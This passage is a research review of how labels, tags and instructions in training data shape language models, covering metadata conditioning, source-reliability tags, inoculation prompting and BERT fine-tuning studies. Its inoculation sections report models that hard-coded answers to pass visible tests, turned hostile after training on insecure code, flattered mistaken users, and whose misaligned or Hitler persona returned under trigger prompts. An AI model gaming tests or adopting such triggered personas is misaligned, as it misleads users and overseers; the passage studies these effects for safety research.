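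In another test, each model received the beginning of a text and had to finish it. The researchers then checked whether the grammars allowed the complete text. The table gives the share of valid texts when the models had no labels.

| Labels seen in training | 5 symbols in prompt | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.810 | 0.834 | 0.816 | 0.834 |
| One | 0.802 | 0.820 | 0.884 | 0.860 |
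| Three | 0.072 | 0.884 | 0.878 | 0.856 |
| Five | 0.000 | 0.740 | 0.830 | 0.824 |

The models trained with three or five labels failed almost completely when given five symbols. When given 25, all three labelled models did slightly better than the unlabelled one, though the model trained with all five labels barely improved on it. These gains were much smaller than the losses at five symbols.

### Two factors in a prediction without labels

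Higuchi and colleagues explain these results by dividing the model's task in two. Let *x* be the text so far, *j* its labels and *G* the grammar that produced it. Without the labels, the probability of a grammar is

*p*(*G*|*x*) = Σ *p*(*G*|*x*, *j*) *p*(*j*|*x*),

where the sum runs over all possible labels. The first factor is the probability of the grammar when the label is known. The second is the probability of the label given the text. A model that receives the label in training can concentrate on the first factor and gets less practice at the second, which it needs when the label is missing.

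Suppose a text comes from either an encyclopedia or a forum, and its style is formal or casual. Given the opening words, an encyclopedia text has a 0.9 probability of being formal and a forum post 0.2. The words also suggest an encyclopedia, with a probability of 0.8. The correct probability of a formal style is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.

A model trained with source labels might learn exactly how formal each source is, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, but fail to infer the source from a few words. If it gives each source a probability of 0.5, its answer is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55. A model trained without labels might correctly infer source probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 but learn each source's style less accurately, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3. Its answer is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.70, which is closer to the correct answer of 0.76.

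After a few paragraphs, the source should be easy to recognise. If the correct probability that it is an encyclopedia is now 0.98, the correct answer is about 0.89. If the first model's estimate of that probability rises to 0.95, its answer is about 0.87. The second model's estimate is exactly right, but its answer is only 0.79. The first model, which was trained with labels, now does better, as it did with longer prompts in the experiment.

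The formula also suggests why five labels gave almost no benefit. They identify the grammar completely, so the first factor is 1 for one grammar and 0 for the other 31. Without the labels, the result depends only on the second factor, which training with labels weakens.

A minimal model shows how a visible label could reduce this practice. Suppose a network has to output *t*, which is 1 or −1. The text gives it a noisy clue, *x* = *t* + noise, where the noise has variance *v*. The label input *c* equals *t* when the label is present and 0 when it is missing, which happens in a fraction *q* of the training texts. If the network computes *ax* + *bc*, its average squared error is

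(1 − *q*)[(1 − *a* − *b*)² + *a*²*v*] + *q*[(1 − *a*)² + *a*²*v*].

The best value of *b* is 1 − *a*, because the label can then supply whatever the text clue doesn't. That leaves *a*²*v* + *q*(1 − *a*)², which is smallest when

*a* = *q* / (*q* + *v*).

For a short text with *v* = 1, a network trained without labels gives the clue a weight of 0.50. The weight falls to 0.33 when half the training texts have labels and to 0.09 when 90 per cent do. For a long text with *v* = 0.05, the three weights are 0.95, 0.91 and 0.67. Showing labels during training makes the network rely less on the text, and the relative drop is largest when the text gives little evidence.

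This network has to use the same weight *a* whether or not the label is present. A larger network could avoid this compromise by processing the text differently when blanks replace the label. The experiment doesn't show whether the transformers did this.

### Equal prediction error and unequal completions

One result fits the two-factor account poorly. When tested without labels, all four models predicted the next symbol of real texts about equally well. The model trained without labels and the one trained with five had errors of 0.8867 and 0.8866 at position 5, and 0.7471 and 0.7476 at position 25. If training with labels had damaged inference from short texts, one would expect the models trained with labels to have higher error at the early positions.

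Higuchi and colleagues suggest that better learning of the first factor makes up for worse learning of the second. That may be right, but the two effects would have to cancel almost exactly at every position and for every number of labels.

The way the models completed the texts may explain part of the contrast. With a prompt of one symbol, the model trained with one label had an accuracy of 0.200 ± 0.400. Five runs would produce these figures if one run got every completion right and the other four got none right. This could happen if the model always chose the most probable next symbol, because identical prompts would then have identical completions. A tiny difference between two probabilities could lead to a completely different completion.

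A model that gave 2 per cent of its probability to forbidden symbols would have an error about 0.02 higher, which is roughly 40 times the largest difference between these models. The scores of 0.072 and 0.000 may therefore exaggerate how much the labels harmed the models' knowledge of the grammars. The probes are separate evidence, but they show only that the labels weren't linearly readable after five symbols.

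The comparison also has a simpler confound. The model without labels was trained on twice as many unlabelled texts as the others, so it had twice as much practice at the tested task. Training another model on half as many unlabelled texts, and no labelled ones, would show how much of the deficit came from the difference in practice and how much from the labels.

### Faster training on web pages

Labels have given better results on real text. Gao and colleagues used MeCo to train their main model, with 1.6 billion parameters, on 160 billion tokens. It matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens, with 33 per cent less text. On the same amount of text, MeCo improved on ordinary training by 0.2 points for a model with 600 million parameters, 1.0 for 1.6 billion, and 0.6 for both 3 billion and 8 billion.

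To estimate the effect of chance, the researchers repeated the last tenth of ordinary training on three different sets of documents. The average score varied by only 0.1 points. But all three runs shared the first nine tenths of training, so runs from different starting weights might vary more.

Training with labels improved results on the tasks but, as with the artificial grammars, didn't improve the prediction of ordinary text. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error in which lower is better, was 13.3 for MeCo and 13.2 for standard training.

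The benefit also didn't depend on the meaning of the web address. When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with its own random string, the average was still 56.7. A topic written by another language model gave 56.6, while the last part of the domain alone, such as "org", gave 56.2. They conclude that labels help by showing which documents belong together. They suggest that a model may learn to give more weight to useful sources or form a more structured representation of the whole collection, but they didn't test either explanation.

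*Beyond URLs*, published in November 2025, examined more kinds of label. The researchers trained models on 100 billion tokens, leaving the label out of 10 per cent of the text, and then tested them on nine tasks with the label left blank. The table gives each model's average score.

| Material before the document in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.7 |
| Empty label markers | 46.7 |
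| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6 |
| Quality score in tenths | 47.3 |
| Topic and format from a fixed list | 46.7 |
| Topic and format in free wording | 47.3 |
| Five new tokens, the same for every document | 47.1 |

A model given the full address or the detailed quality score needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. The less detailed labels made no difference.

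The last row of the table is a control. The five tokens had no meaning and never changed, so they couldn't give the model any information about a document, yet they produced a 0.4-point gain, compared with 1.0 point for the full address. Some of the benefit credited to labels may therefore come from having extra tokens at the start. Attention from words to one of the five tokens was much weaker in high-quality documents than in others, so the model may have used the tokens to record something it had inferred on its own.

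A label can also help as a prediction target. When the researchers put the freely worded topic and format after the document and trained the model to predict them, the average was 47.3, the same as when this label was an input. Training this way also avoided giving the model a label input that would be missing at test time.

The same paper gives the best evidence here of an internal change. Topic probes did somewhat better on models trained with labels, even when the label's place was empty. The probes classified passages of at most 100 tokens into 20 topics. Detailed labels had a small but consistent advantage over coarse ones.

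Better decodability didn't always improve performance, though. The coarse labels also made topics easier to decode, but they had no effect on the average score.

*MAPLE* (2026) reports that training on news text with information about where it came from brought a modest but consistent benefit beyond supplying that information at test time. This suggests that the models had learned to use the source during training, beyond what any language model could do when given it in the prompt.

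### Text length, label detail and training schedule

Differences in prompt length explain some of the conflict. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi tested their models with the question alone and with five worked examples before it. The model trained with web addresses averaged 46.9 without examples and 47.8 with them. The ordinary model averaged 46.7 both times, so the labelled model's advantage almost disappeared when the prompt was short.

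Their other models followed a similar pattern. The one trained with quality scores rose from 45.8 to 46.6, and the one trained with topics and formats from 46.3 to 46.7. In all, six of the seven models trained with labels did better with examples. The two-factor account predicts this, because labelled training should matter less, or even help, once the text provides the information that the label would have given.

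However, five examples both lengthen the prompt and show the model what kind of answer to give. A fairer test would add the same amount of related text without worked answers.

The effect of label detail is harder to reconcile. More labels worsened performance on short prompts with the artificial grammars, but detailed labels usually helped more than coarse ones on web pages. One possible reason is that five labels fully specified a grammar, leaving the model little to infer, whereas even a full web address doesn't determine most of a page's contents.

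The level of detail in labels must depend on what they distinguish, as well as on how many different labels there are. In *Beyond URLs*, a fixed list that allowed 576 combinations of topic and format brought no gain, while detailed quality scores with only 26 possible values (25 to 50) did.

Too little training on unlabelled text is unlikely to be the only reason the grammar models did badly on short prompts. Half of their training texts had no labels, compared with 10 per cent for the web models.

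Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi also tried MeCo's schedule and couldn't reproduce its gain. Their version scored 46.2 without examples and 46.7 with five, no better than ordinary training. They suggest that different data, models or scoring methods may explain the discrepancy. The web address did help in their experiment under the even mixture, but Gao and colleagues found both schedules useful, so neither schedule is clearly better.

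Text length has the most support of the three explanations because it accounts for results on both artificial and real text, but it doesn't explain why some labels help and others don't. An experiment that varied all three factors in one set of models would be more informative than further comparisons between papers.

### Images generated or recognised without a label

Image generators use label dropout for a different purpose. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. A class-conditional model also receives a category, such as "dog". Classifier-free guidance (Ho and Salimans, 2022) replaces the category with an empty value for some pictures during training, so the same weights learn to produce both pictures of a given category and pictures in general.

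To generate a dog, the network makes one prediction with the label and one without it, and exaggerates the difference. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi borrowed this method for language models. If *s*(*c*) is a possible next word's score with the label and *s*(∅) its score without, the new score is

*s*(∅) + *γ*[*s*(*c*) − *s*(∅)].

With *γ* = 0 the label has no effect, and with *γ* = 1 it has its ordinary effect. If a medical label ordinarily raises a word's score from 1 to 3, then with *γ* = 1.5 the score becomes 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4.

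The researchers asked GPT-4o to rate continuations of health-related prompts out of ten. For the model trained with topics and formats, guidance raised the average rating from 8.01 to 9.07. For an ordinary model with the same text in front of the prompt, the average changed from 7.75 to 7.66. But when the label was a quality score and the prompts were about history, guidance helped the ordinary model more. A large *γ* can also make the model state falsehoods. With a fashion label and *γ* = 4, the model said Julius Caesar was assassinated because he wore too much jewellery.

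The topic and format labels worked well for steering the model, even though they hadn't improved its average score on the tasks. A strong response to a label therefore doesn't imply that the label improved the model's knowledge.

Geoffrey Hinton's Forward-Forward networks, introduced in 2022, recognise pictures and receive the category label as part of the input. In ordinary training this would give away the answer, but these networks learn to tell correct labels from wrong ones. Hinton wrote a label into ten pixels at the edge of each picture of a handwritten digit, with one pixel for each possible answer. Some pictures had the correct label and others a wrong one. Each layer learned separately, without backpropagation, to be strongly active for correct pairs and weakly active for wrong ones, with activity measured as the sum of the squares of its units' outputs.

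A layer can't solve this task from the picture alone, because the same picture appears with both correct and wrong labels. It can't solve it from the label alone either, so the units in the first layer have to combine the two.

After training, Hinton could classify a digit by trying each of the ten labels in the input and choosing the one that produced the most activity. He also used a quicker method, in which he set each of the ten label pixels to a neutral 0.1 and trained a classifier to predict the digit from the hidden layers' activity.

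The neutral label is the average of the ten real ones, so the input to each first-layer unit, before the unit applies its fixed function, is the average of its inputs under the ten labels. This is a milder change than setting the label to zero, which the researchers did with the toy autoencoder, because the label pixels still sum to 1.

If the classifier succeeds, the hidden layers must encode the digit's identity even when the input doesn't include the label. But the classifier's accuracy measures only how well the identity can be decoded. It doesn't show how much the hidden activity differs from the activity when the correct label is given, or whether the hidden layers encode the picture and the label in the same way.

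### The same text with and without its label

Neither Higuchi and colleagues nor *Beyond URLs* compares the same text's activation vectors with and without its label in the same model, so neither directly measures how much those vectors depend on the label at test time.

There is indirect evidence of such dependence. The grammar models predicted text much better when they had the labels, and web addresses changed the MeCo model's answers. Something inside these models must therefore differ when the label is present, but we can't tell from the output whether the label changes the model's representation of the text or only how the model uses that representation.

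Attention is also a poor substitute for this measurement. *Beyond URLs* reports that much of the models' attention went to the opening "https://", which carries no information about a page. Training with only that part brought no gain (46.6, compared with 46.7 for ordinary training), while training with only the domain gave 47.2.

Models trained with label dropout are well suited to the direct test because their training included empty labels. A researcher could run the same page through the model with its own label, with no label and with a label from another page, then compare the activation vectors at each word. Any difference would be hard to attribute to an unfamiliar input.

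To show integration, a researcher would have to remove the directions that encode the label and check whether the rest of the activity still changed when the label was dropped. A change in the full vectors wouldn't be enough, because a separate code for the label would also disappear when the label did. If the model infers a missing label from the text, the vectors with and without the label should move closer together as the page goes on. If they stay apart after the text has made the source obvious, the model is probably keeping the supplied label as a separate piece of information.

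## Tags and instructions that mark training text as reliable or unwanted

A category name such as "dog" adds information about an example. Developers can also attach labels that qualify an example, such as a tag that marks a claim as unreliable or an instruction that presents bad behaviour as something the user requested. A model may learn the content with that qualification or without it.

A web address can hint at reliability too, but it also reveals a page's topic and style. Tags with no meaning of their own allow a cleaner test.

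### Two random strings as source tags

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues first described such a test in 2023 and reported it in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024). They fine-tuned (trained further) Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, on facts about 4,000 famous people, most of whom they renamed with random aliases. A "definition" such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" linked the alias "xyz" to Cleopatra, and "qwerty" was one of two source tags.

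Training had two stages:

1. The model learned from definitions and from questions with answers, such as "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen". Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did.
2. The model learned from definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. This stage contained no questions, so only the tag indicated whether to rely on a definition.

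The researchers then asked about the new aliases without mentioning any tag. The model's answers agreed more often with definitions that had the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. Each run used new random strings, so the difference must have come from the first stage.

During training, the model learned to predict the words of the reliable and unreliable definitions about equally well. It had therefore memorised the unreliable definitions too, but used them less when answering questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training changed what the model learned from later examples.

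The effect depended on how consistently each tag had matched the truth. When half of the definitions with each tag were true, the tag made no difference. When 95 per cent of the definitions with the reliable tag were true and 95 per cent of those with the unreliable tag were false, the model relied more on false definitions with the reliable tag than on true ones with the unreliable tag.

One result doesn't fit the idea that the model had learned to trust the reliable tag. The researchers gave some second-stage definitions a third tag, which the model had never seen. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on these definitions than on those with the reliable tag. The researchers have no explanation for this. When they merged the two stages into one, the model did better on the definitions with the reliable tag.

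The basic effect also appeared in three other language models, in a small transformer trained from scratch on number puzzles, and in an image network. In the Pythia family, it became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with model size. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also cite a similar result by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which putting a fixed string before useful documents helped a model answer questions about them. Krasheninnikov's team used only artificial data, so it isn't known how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

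### Whether the tag leaves a readable trace

The model might store each definition with its tag, then use the tag when answering a question. To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained linear probes to predict which tag had accompanied an alias's definition, using the model's activity as it processed a question about that alias.

The probes did no better than chance with the usual word order, but they succeeded when the alias came before the tag, as in "xyz qwerty Cleopatra". Implicit meta-learning occurred with both orders, so it doesn't seem to require a linearly readable tag. With the usual order, the tag affected what the model learned without becoming decodable from the model's activity, so it counts as neither integrated nor associated.

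However, this evidence has gaps. The probes could have missed a nonlinear code. The researchers also probed only aliases from the first stage, but the effect concerns definitions from the second.

They suggest a mechanism that needs no stored tag. Let *g*_D be the gradient of the error on a definition and *g*_Q the gradient of the error on a question about the same alias. A step of plain gradient descent on the definition changes the weights by −*ηg*_D, where *η* is the learning rate. The error on the question then changes by about

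−*η*(*g*_Q · *g*_D).

If both gradients have length 1 and *η* is 0.1, a training step on the definition lowers the question's error by 0.03 when the cosine between the gradients is 0.3, but by only 0.005 when the cosine is 0.05. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that after the first stage, before the model had trained on any of the new definitions, the two gradients were more closely aligned for definitions with the reliable tag than for those with the unreliable one. It remains unclear why the first stage has this effect.

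### Instructions that ask for an unwanted trait

Two papers from October 2025 used a label to keep a model from generalising an unwanted trait in its training data. The method, called inoculation prompting, puts an instruction asking for that trait in the training examples and leaves the instruction out after training.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on maths problems whose answers were written in Spanish, in capital letters. Models trained without a special instruction learned both habits. The researchers then repeated the training with an instruction either to respond in Spanish or to use capitals. The table gives results, as percentages of answers, for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, under two test prompts that mentioned neither habit.

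| Instruction in training | "You are a helpful assistant.": English capitals | Same prompt: Spanish, no capitals | "Be concise." added: English capitals | Same prompt: Spanish, no capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Respond in Spanish | 35 | 4 | 75 | 0 |
| Use capitals | 0 | 100 | 0 | 96 |

The training answers were the same in all three rows, so the instruction determined which habit carried over to other prompts. The instruction worked less reliably for Spanish. With the shorter prompt, 61 per cent of that model's answers showed both habits or neither, and adding two words to the prompt more than doubled the share of answers in English capitals.

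Tan and colleagues also applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. After learning to write insecure code, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave some hostile or dangerous answers to everyday questions. When every training example included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", such answers almost disappeared in tests without that instruction, but the model still wrote insecure code.

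The instruction has to evoke the trait. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention flawed code gave no protection. In another experiment, the researchers first taught Qwen2.5-7B to speak German as "Alice" and Spanish as "Bob", then fine-tuned it on German answers. When "You are Alice" preceded those answers, the model still spoke Spanish as Bob after fine-tuning. It switched to German when the training prompt was neutral, or when the prompt was "You are Alice" but the model had never learned about Alice. The label's effect therefore depended on what the model already associated with it.

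Meaning is only part of the explanation, though. GPT-4.1 named the owl as its favourite animal about 10 per cent of the time, and 25 per cent after training on number lists written by a copy of itself that had been told to love owls. An instruction to hate owls prevented the increase, but an instruction to love birds didn't.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested smaller models on four tasks in a separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained Qwen 2 7B on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding its answer. All four training instructions that asked for such cheating reduced it in later tests, and with two of them the model solved more problems properly than it had before training. The method also reduced flattery of mistaken users in Gemma 2B, reliance on a misleading cue in Llama 3 8B, and rudeness in Qwen 2 7B. Its effect depended on wording, with "Behave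 as if the above solution is correct" working much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

### How far a trained change carries over

Wichers and colleagues explain the method with a simple model. Training with the instruction changes how strongly the network shows a trait, both when the instruction is present and when it is absent. They define

*k* = (change without the instruction) / (change with the instruction).

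If *k* is 1, the change carries over completely. If it is zero, the change appears only when the instruction is present.

Let *a* be the strength of the trait before training without the instruction, and *s* its strength before training with the instruction. Suppose that training with the instruction brings the trait to the level *t* found in the training data. The change with the instruction is then *t* − *s*, and the strength after training without the instruction is

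*a* + *k*(*t* − *s*).

For example, let *a* be 10 and *t* be 80 on a scale of 100. An instruction that already raises the trait to 70 leaves 10 points to learn. With *k* = 1, the model then scores 20 in ordinary use, compared with 80 after training without the instruction. An instruction that has no effect before training leaves 70 points to learn, so it gives no protection if *k* = 1. But if *k* is 0.1, a model trained with that same instruction scores 10 + 0.1 × 70 = 17.

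A low score in ordinary use can therefore mean either that the model learned little of the trait or that it learned the trait thoroughly but shows it mainly when given the instruction. Both models would score 80 with the instruction, so researchers can tell them apart only if they know how strongly the instruction produced the trait before training.

Wichers and colleagues estimated *k* by training GPT-4.1 mini on responses with combinations of two traits, such as playful and brief. They compared the changes in eight traits under four combinations of training data and instruction. In nearly all 32 cases, *k* was close to 1, and it was slightly lower for large changes. An instruction to be brief removed almost all the learned brevity and kept most of the playfulness. But when the responses were empathetic and playful, an instruction to be playful also prevented the model from learning empathy,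 probably because playful responses tend to be empathetic.

In four of the main experiments, instructions that produced more of the unwanted trait before training also tended to prevent it better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. This supports the view that the method works by leaving the model less to learn. The exception was Qwen 2 on the programming task, where none of the instructions made the model cheat before training, yet they still reduced cheating afterward. According to the formula, this is possible only if *k* was below 1.

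The same may be true of emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its instructions often did not produce misaligned answers before training, perhaps because the model refused.

 

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, give figures that allow a rough estimate of *k*. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on five sets of harmful advice, always with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. On average, the copies gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time with an empty prompt and 48.1 per cent with the instruction restored. If the untrained model gave no misaligned answers under either prompt, *k* would be 1.2/48.1, or about 0.02. Even if the instruction had already produced misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time before training, *k* would be only about 0.15. Here the models seem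 to have learned the trait and tied it to a context.

### Prompts that bring the trait back

The context that triggers misaligned answers is much broader than the instruction itself. Tan and colleagues found that both "You write insecure code" and "You write secure code" brought back some misaligned answers on unrelated topics in their inoculated GPT-4.1 models. A prompt describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant didn't, so the presence of a prompt alone can't explain the effect.

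*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that some prompts, even "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", could bring the trait back. The same prompts had no such effect on GPT-4.1 without the extra training or on models trained on secure code. The models had therefore learned the trait during training and weren't just following the prompts.

In another experiment, the researchers mixed 3,000 harmless examples with 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Models trained without inoculation said they were Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question used the unusual answer format of those 90 examples. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated these claims in nine of ten models, and the researchers left out the tenth. When the researchers restored the instruction, the rate rose to nearly 100 per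 cent.

The persona also returned at substantial rates under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from zero to 90 per cent across models that differed only in their random seeds. When a different training instruction was used, the persona returned only under prompts very close to that instruction.

Behaviour trained under a label can spread beyond it even when the label has no everyday meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a newly coined token in its training instructions. Misalignment rose from 0.21 under the default prompt to 0.51 under a prompt with a quarantine cue, and English synonyms for the token often brought the misaligned behaviour back too.

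Training gives a model little reason to limit a learned behavior to one specific instruction. In the insecure-code experiments, every example had the same instruction, so the model never had to distinguish it from its opposite or from a sentence of similar form. The model can also learn to associate the behavior with the subject of the training examples, which may be why a mention of code is enough to trigger it.

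Models can learn such a loose boundary even when developers add no label or instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to at most 0.4 per cent of ordinary questions, but to 25.0 per cent when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string.

An instruction can confine unwanted behaviour more tightly when the model has less to learn. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for obviously incorrect ones. When another model had written the answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned responses to other questions 21.6 per cent of the time once the instruction was restored. When GPT-4.1 had written the answers itself under the same instruction, the rate was 11.6 per cent, and neither a harmless variant of the instruction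 nor its opposite had any effect. This fits the simple model, because GPT-4.1 already gave such answers when asked. But training Qwen3-32B on its own answers didn't help in a similar test.

### Internal activity under related prompts

The trait could return under a related prompt whether the model encodes the instruction separately from the trait or together with it, so these behavioural tests can't show where the model stores the label.

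For each of 18 prompts, Kwon and colleagues recorded their models' activation vectors at the last position before the answer began. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each vector and the average vector for the training examples, which included the instruction. They used a different set of questions to measure misaligned answers.

Prompts that produced more similar activity also brought back more misalignment, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.77 for the 14-billion-parameter version. The correlations were lower, at 0.67 and 0.51, for a separate measure of how similar the prompts were in meaning to the instruction.

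The contrast was sharper for models that had learned to answer in capitals, again under an instruction to do so. Similarity in activity correlated with the return of capitals at 0.90 and 0.92, while similarity in meaning correlated at −0.24 and −0.19. The choice of prompts probably contributed to the negative correlations. "Do not write in uppercase" closely resembles the training instruction but discourages capitals, whereas "Write like a royal herald" doesn't resemble it and may encourage them.

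The researchers chose the layer with the highest correlation, which somewhat favours the internal measure. For capitals, that was the last layer in both models. Activity there largely determines the next word, so two prompts that both lead to capitals should produce similar activity whether or not the model still represents the instruction. The layers chosen for misalignment were further from the output, so the misalignment result is more informative about the label.

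Kwon and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. They didn't test whether erasing the activity that the prompts had in common would remove the trait, or whether the model would still understand the instruction without it. They also compared the prompts only in the fine-tuned models. Before fine-tuning, the model may already have represented "You give bad advice" and "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in similar ways. If so, fine-tuning could have attached the trait to that existing pattern.

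## Labels taught to a model that already has the concept

An ordinary label, like the misaligned answers in Kwon and colleagues' models, may become attached to a pattern of activity that already exists in the network. A network that starts from random weights has to learn what dogs look like while it learns to produce the word "dog". But a language model pretrained on a great deal of praise and complaint probably already represents the difference between them, so training it to label reviews as positive or negative may only have to map that representation to the labels.

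Fine-tuning a classifier usually begins with a new output layer whose weights are small and random. Suppose a review's features have length 1, and the new weights for each of two labels have length 0.01. Both labels start with a probability of about 0.5, so the error, *p* − *y*, is about −0.5 for the correct label and 0.5 for the other. The gradient for the correct label's weights is that label's error multiplied by the features, so its length is about 0.5. The gradient at the features is the sum of each label's error multiplied by its weights, so its length is at most about 0.01.

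At first, plain gradient descent therefore changes the mapping but hardly changes the features. If the features already separate the labels, the error may become small before the features change much. Many optimisers rescale the step for each weight, which narrows the gap between how fast the mapping and the features change, so researchers have to measure how much the features change in practice.

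### How fine-tuning changed BERT

Much of the early evidence comes from BERT. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) describes fine-tuning the 12-layer version on three tasks and using representational similarity analysis to compare each layer before and after. One task, MNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. After training on it, the second-to-last layer still had a similarity of 0.84 to the original, where 1 would mean that the layer arranged words as before. When the researchers froze the lower layers and trained only the rest, accuracy on MNLI did not fall much unless they froze the last two layers as well.

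The 0.84 figure probably understates the effect of the labels. It was measured on Wikipedia sentences, and the representations changed much more on text from the task itself.

The depth of the change also depended on the task. Training BERT to answer questions about a passage left the first seven layers mostly unchanged. Training it on dependency parsing, which links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on grammatically, changed the model from layer 4 or 5 onwards. Probes could already read much of this grammatical information from BERT before this training, so a concept can be readable in a pretrained model and still change a lot when the model learns labels for it.

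Merchant and colleagues also probed for eight linguistic properties, such as parts of speech. No score fell by more than three points after fine-tuning, whereas a BERT with random weights scored 6 to 41 points lower than the original.

Scores like these can change little even when a layer's arrangement of examples changes a lot. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, divided each layer's activation vectors into non-overlapping clusters, each containing only one label. In the last layer of the smallest of five BERT models, fine-tuning on parts of speech reduced the number of clusters from 3,936 to 20, while the accuracy of a separately trained probe rose only from 90.76 to 91.67 per cent.

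Before fine-tuning, the 12-layer model already had a single cluster for each label in four of the five tasks. Fine-tuning still moved the clusters apart, which surprised Zhou and Srikumar because the labels were already separable. As in neural collapse, some training error probably remained, and wider gaps between clusters reduce it. However, the model kept much of its original arrangement. In the higher layers, the distances between clusters after fine-tuning correlated with the original distances at more than 0.5.

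Labels for one task can also damage concepts that matter for another. Part-of-speech labels put all prepositions in one class. After fine-tuning on those labels, each of the 40 categories of preposition meaning was closer to its nearest neighbour, and a probe's accuracy at telling the categories apart fell from 87.75 to 83.24 per cent. Fine-tuning had slightly changed the model's existing concepts as well as attaching names to them.

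Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, grouped the words in each layer of BERT into 600 clusters without using labels, then checked what the members of each cluster had in common. Before fine-tuning, no cluster belonged mainly to positive or negative sentences. After BERT was fine-tuned to classify sentiment, such clusters appeared in the top layers, while the lower layers kept many of their original ones. Fewer than 5 per cent of the final layer's clusters still matched a part of speech, compared with more than 80 per cent when BERT was fine-tuned on parts of speech instead.

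The loss of grammatical clusters is consistent with Merchant and colleagues' probe results, because a probe can detect differences too small to form separate clusters. The lower layers also kept more of the grammatical clusters.

ALBERT, a model that uses the same weights in every layer, was an exception. Its clusters overlapped with the original ones only in the first two or three layers. Durrani and colleagues suggest that sharing weights left it less able to preserve what it had learned. Any change to ALBERT's shared weights affects every layer, whereas BERT can adapt its top layers to a label without changing the lower ones.

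Later work on larger models also found little reorganisation in the early layers. *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024) compared models on exam questions from 57 subjects. Fine-tuning left questions from different subjects largely mixed together in the early layers. Putting five solved questions in the prompt made these layers group exam questions by subject, without changing the weights.

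### Inferring a category and producing its label

A prompt with solved examples can also teach a pretrained model new names for a category. Researchers call this in-context learning. A prompt might contain 16 pairs of sentences, each followed by "true" if the first sentence implies the second and "false" if it doesn't, and then a new pair without an answer. The model can often still solve the task when "cat" and "dog" replace "true" and "false" throughout the prompt.

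Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, proposed that the model first infers the category and then, in later layers, converts it into whichever word the examples use. If so, the inferred category should have the same representation whether its label is "true" or "cat". They tested this by copying activity from one run of the model into another:

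1. The model receives a prompt that uses "true" and "false", and its answer to the new pair is "true".
2. The model receives another prompt that uses "cat" and "dog", with a different new pair, and its answer is "dog".
3. At one layer, the researchers replace the activation vector of the second prompt's last token with the vector from the first run. The remaining layers then finish the calculation.

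If the copied vector doesn't yet contain the answer, the output should stay "dog". If it contains the category but not yet the word, the output should be "cat", which neither run would have produced by itself. If it already contains the word, the output should be "true".

All three outcomes occurred in Google's Gemma-7B. Copying at layers 1 to 17 usually left the answer as "dog". Copying at layers 18 to 20 produced the predicted word at least 70 per cent of the time for nearly every pair of label words. From layer 21 onwards, "true" became increasingly common. The table gives the results for "cat" and "dog" on MNLI in four models. The last column gives the approximate layers at which copying produced the predicted word.

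| Model | Accuracy with "true" and "false" (%) | Accuracy with "cat" and "dog" (%) | Total layers | Effective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 88.9 | 70.2 | 28 | 18–20 |
| Mistral-7B | 84.2 | 69.1 | 32 | 15–19 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 93.9 | 91.2 | 46 | 24–29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95.6 | 94.9 | 80 | 34–52 |

The effective layers were similar for other label words and for film reviews. Tao and colleagues got a matching result in Gemma-7B with a linear probe, which they trained on runs with "true" and "false" and tested on runs with other label words. The probe worked well in layers 15 to 20, but its accuracy fell to chance in the last eight layers.

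The copied vector might contain only a description of the new sentence pair, from which the later layers compute the answer again. To test this, the researchers gave the first run a different task, such as deciding whether the sentences came from government files or fiction. Only that run had information about the task, so the later layers of the second run couldn't have computed the answer from a description of the sentences. Copying still often transferred the answer, beginning at about the same layers. This control is weaker than the main experiment because the success rates varied and Gemma-7B's accuracy was only about 60 per cent on three of the four substitute tasks.

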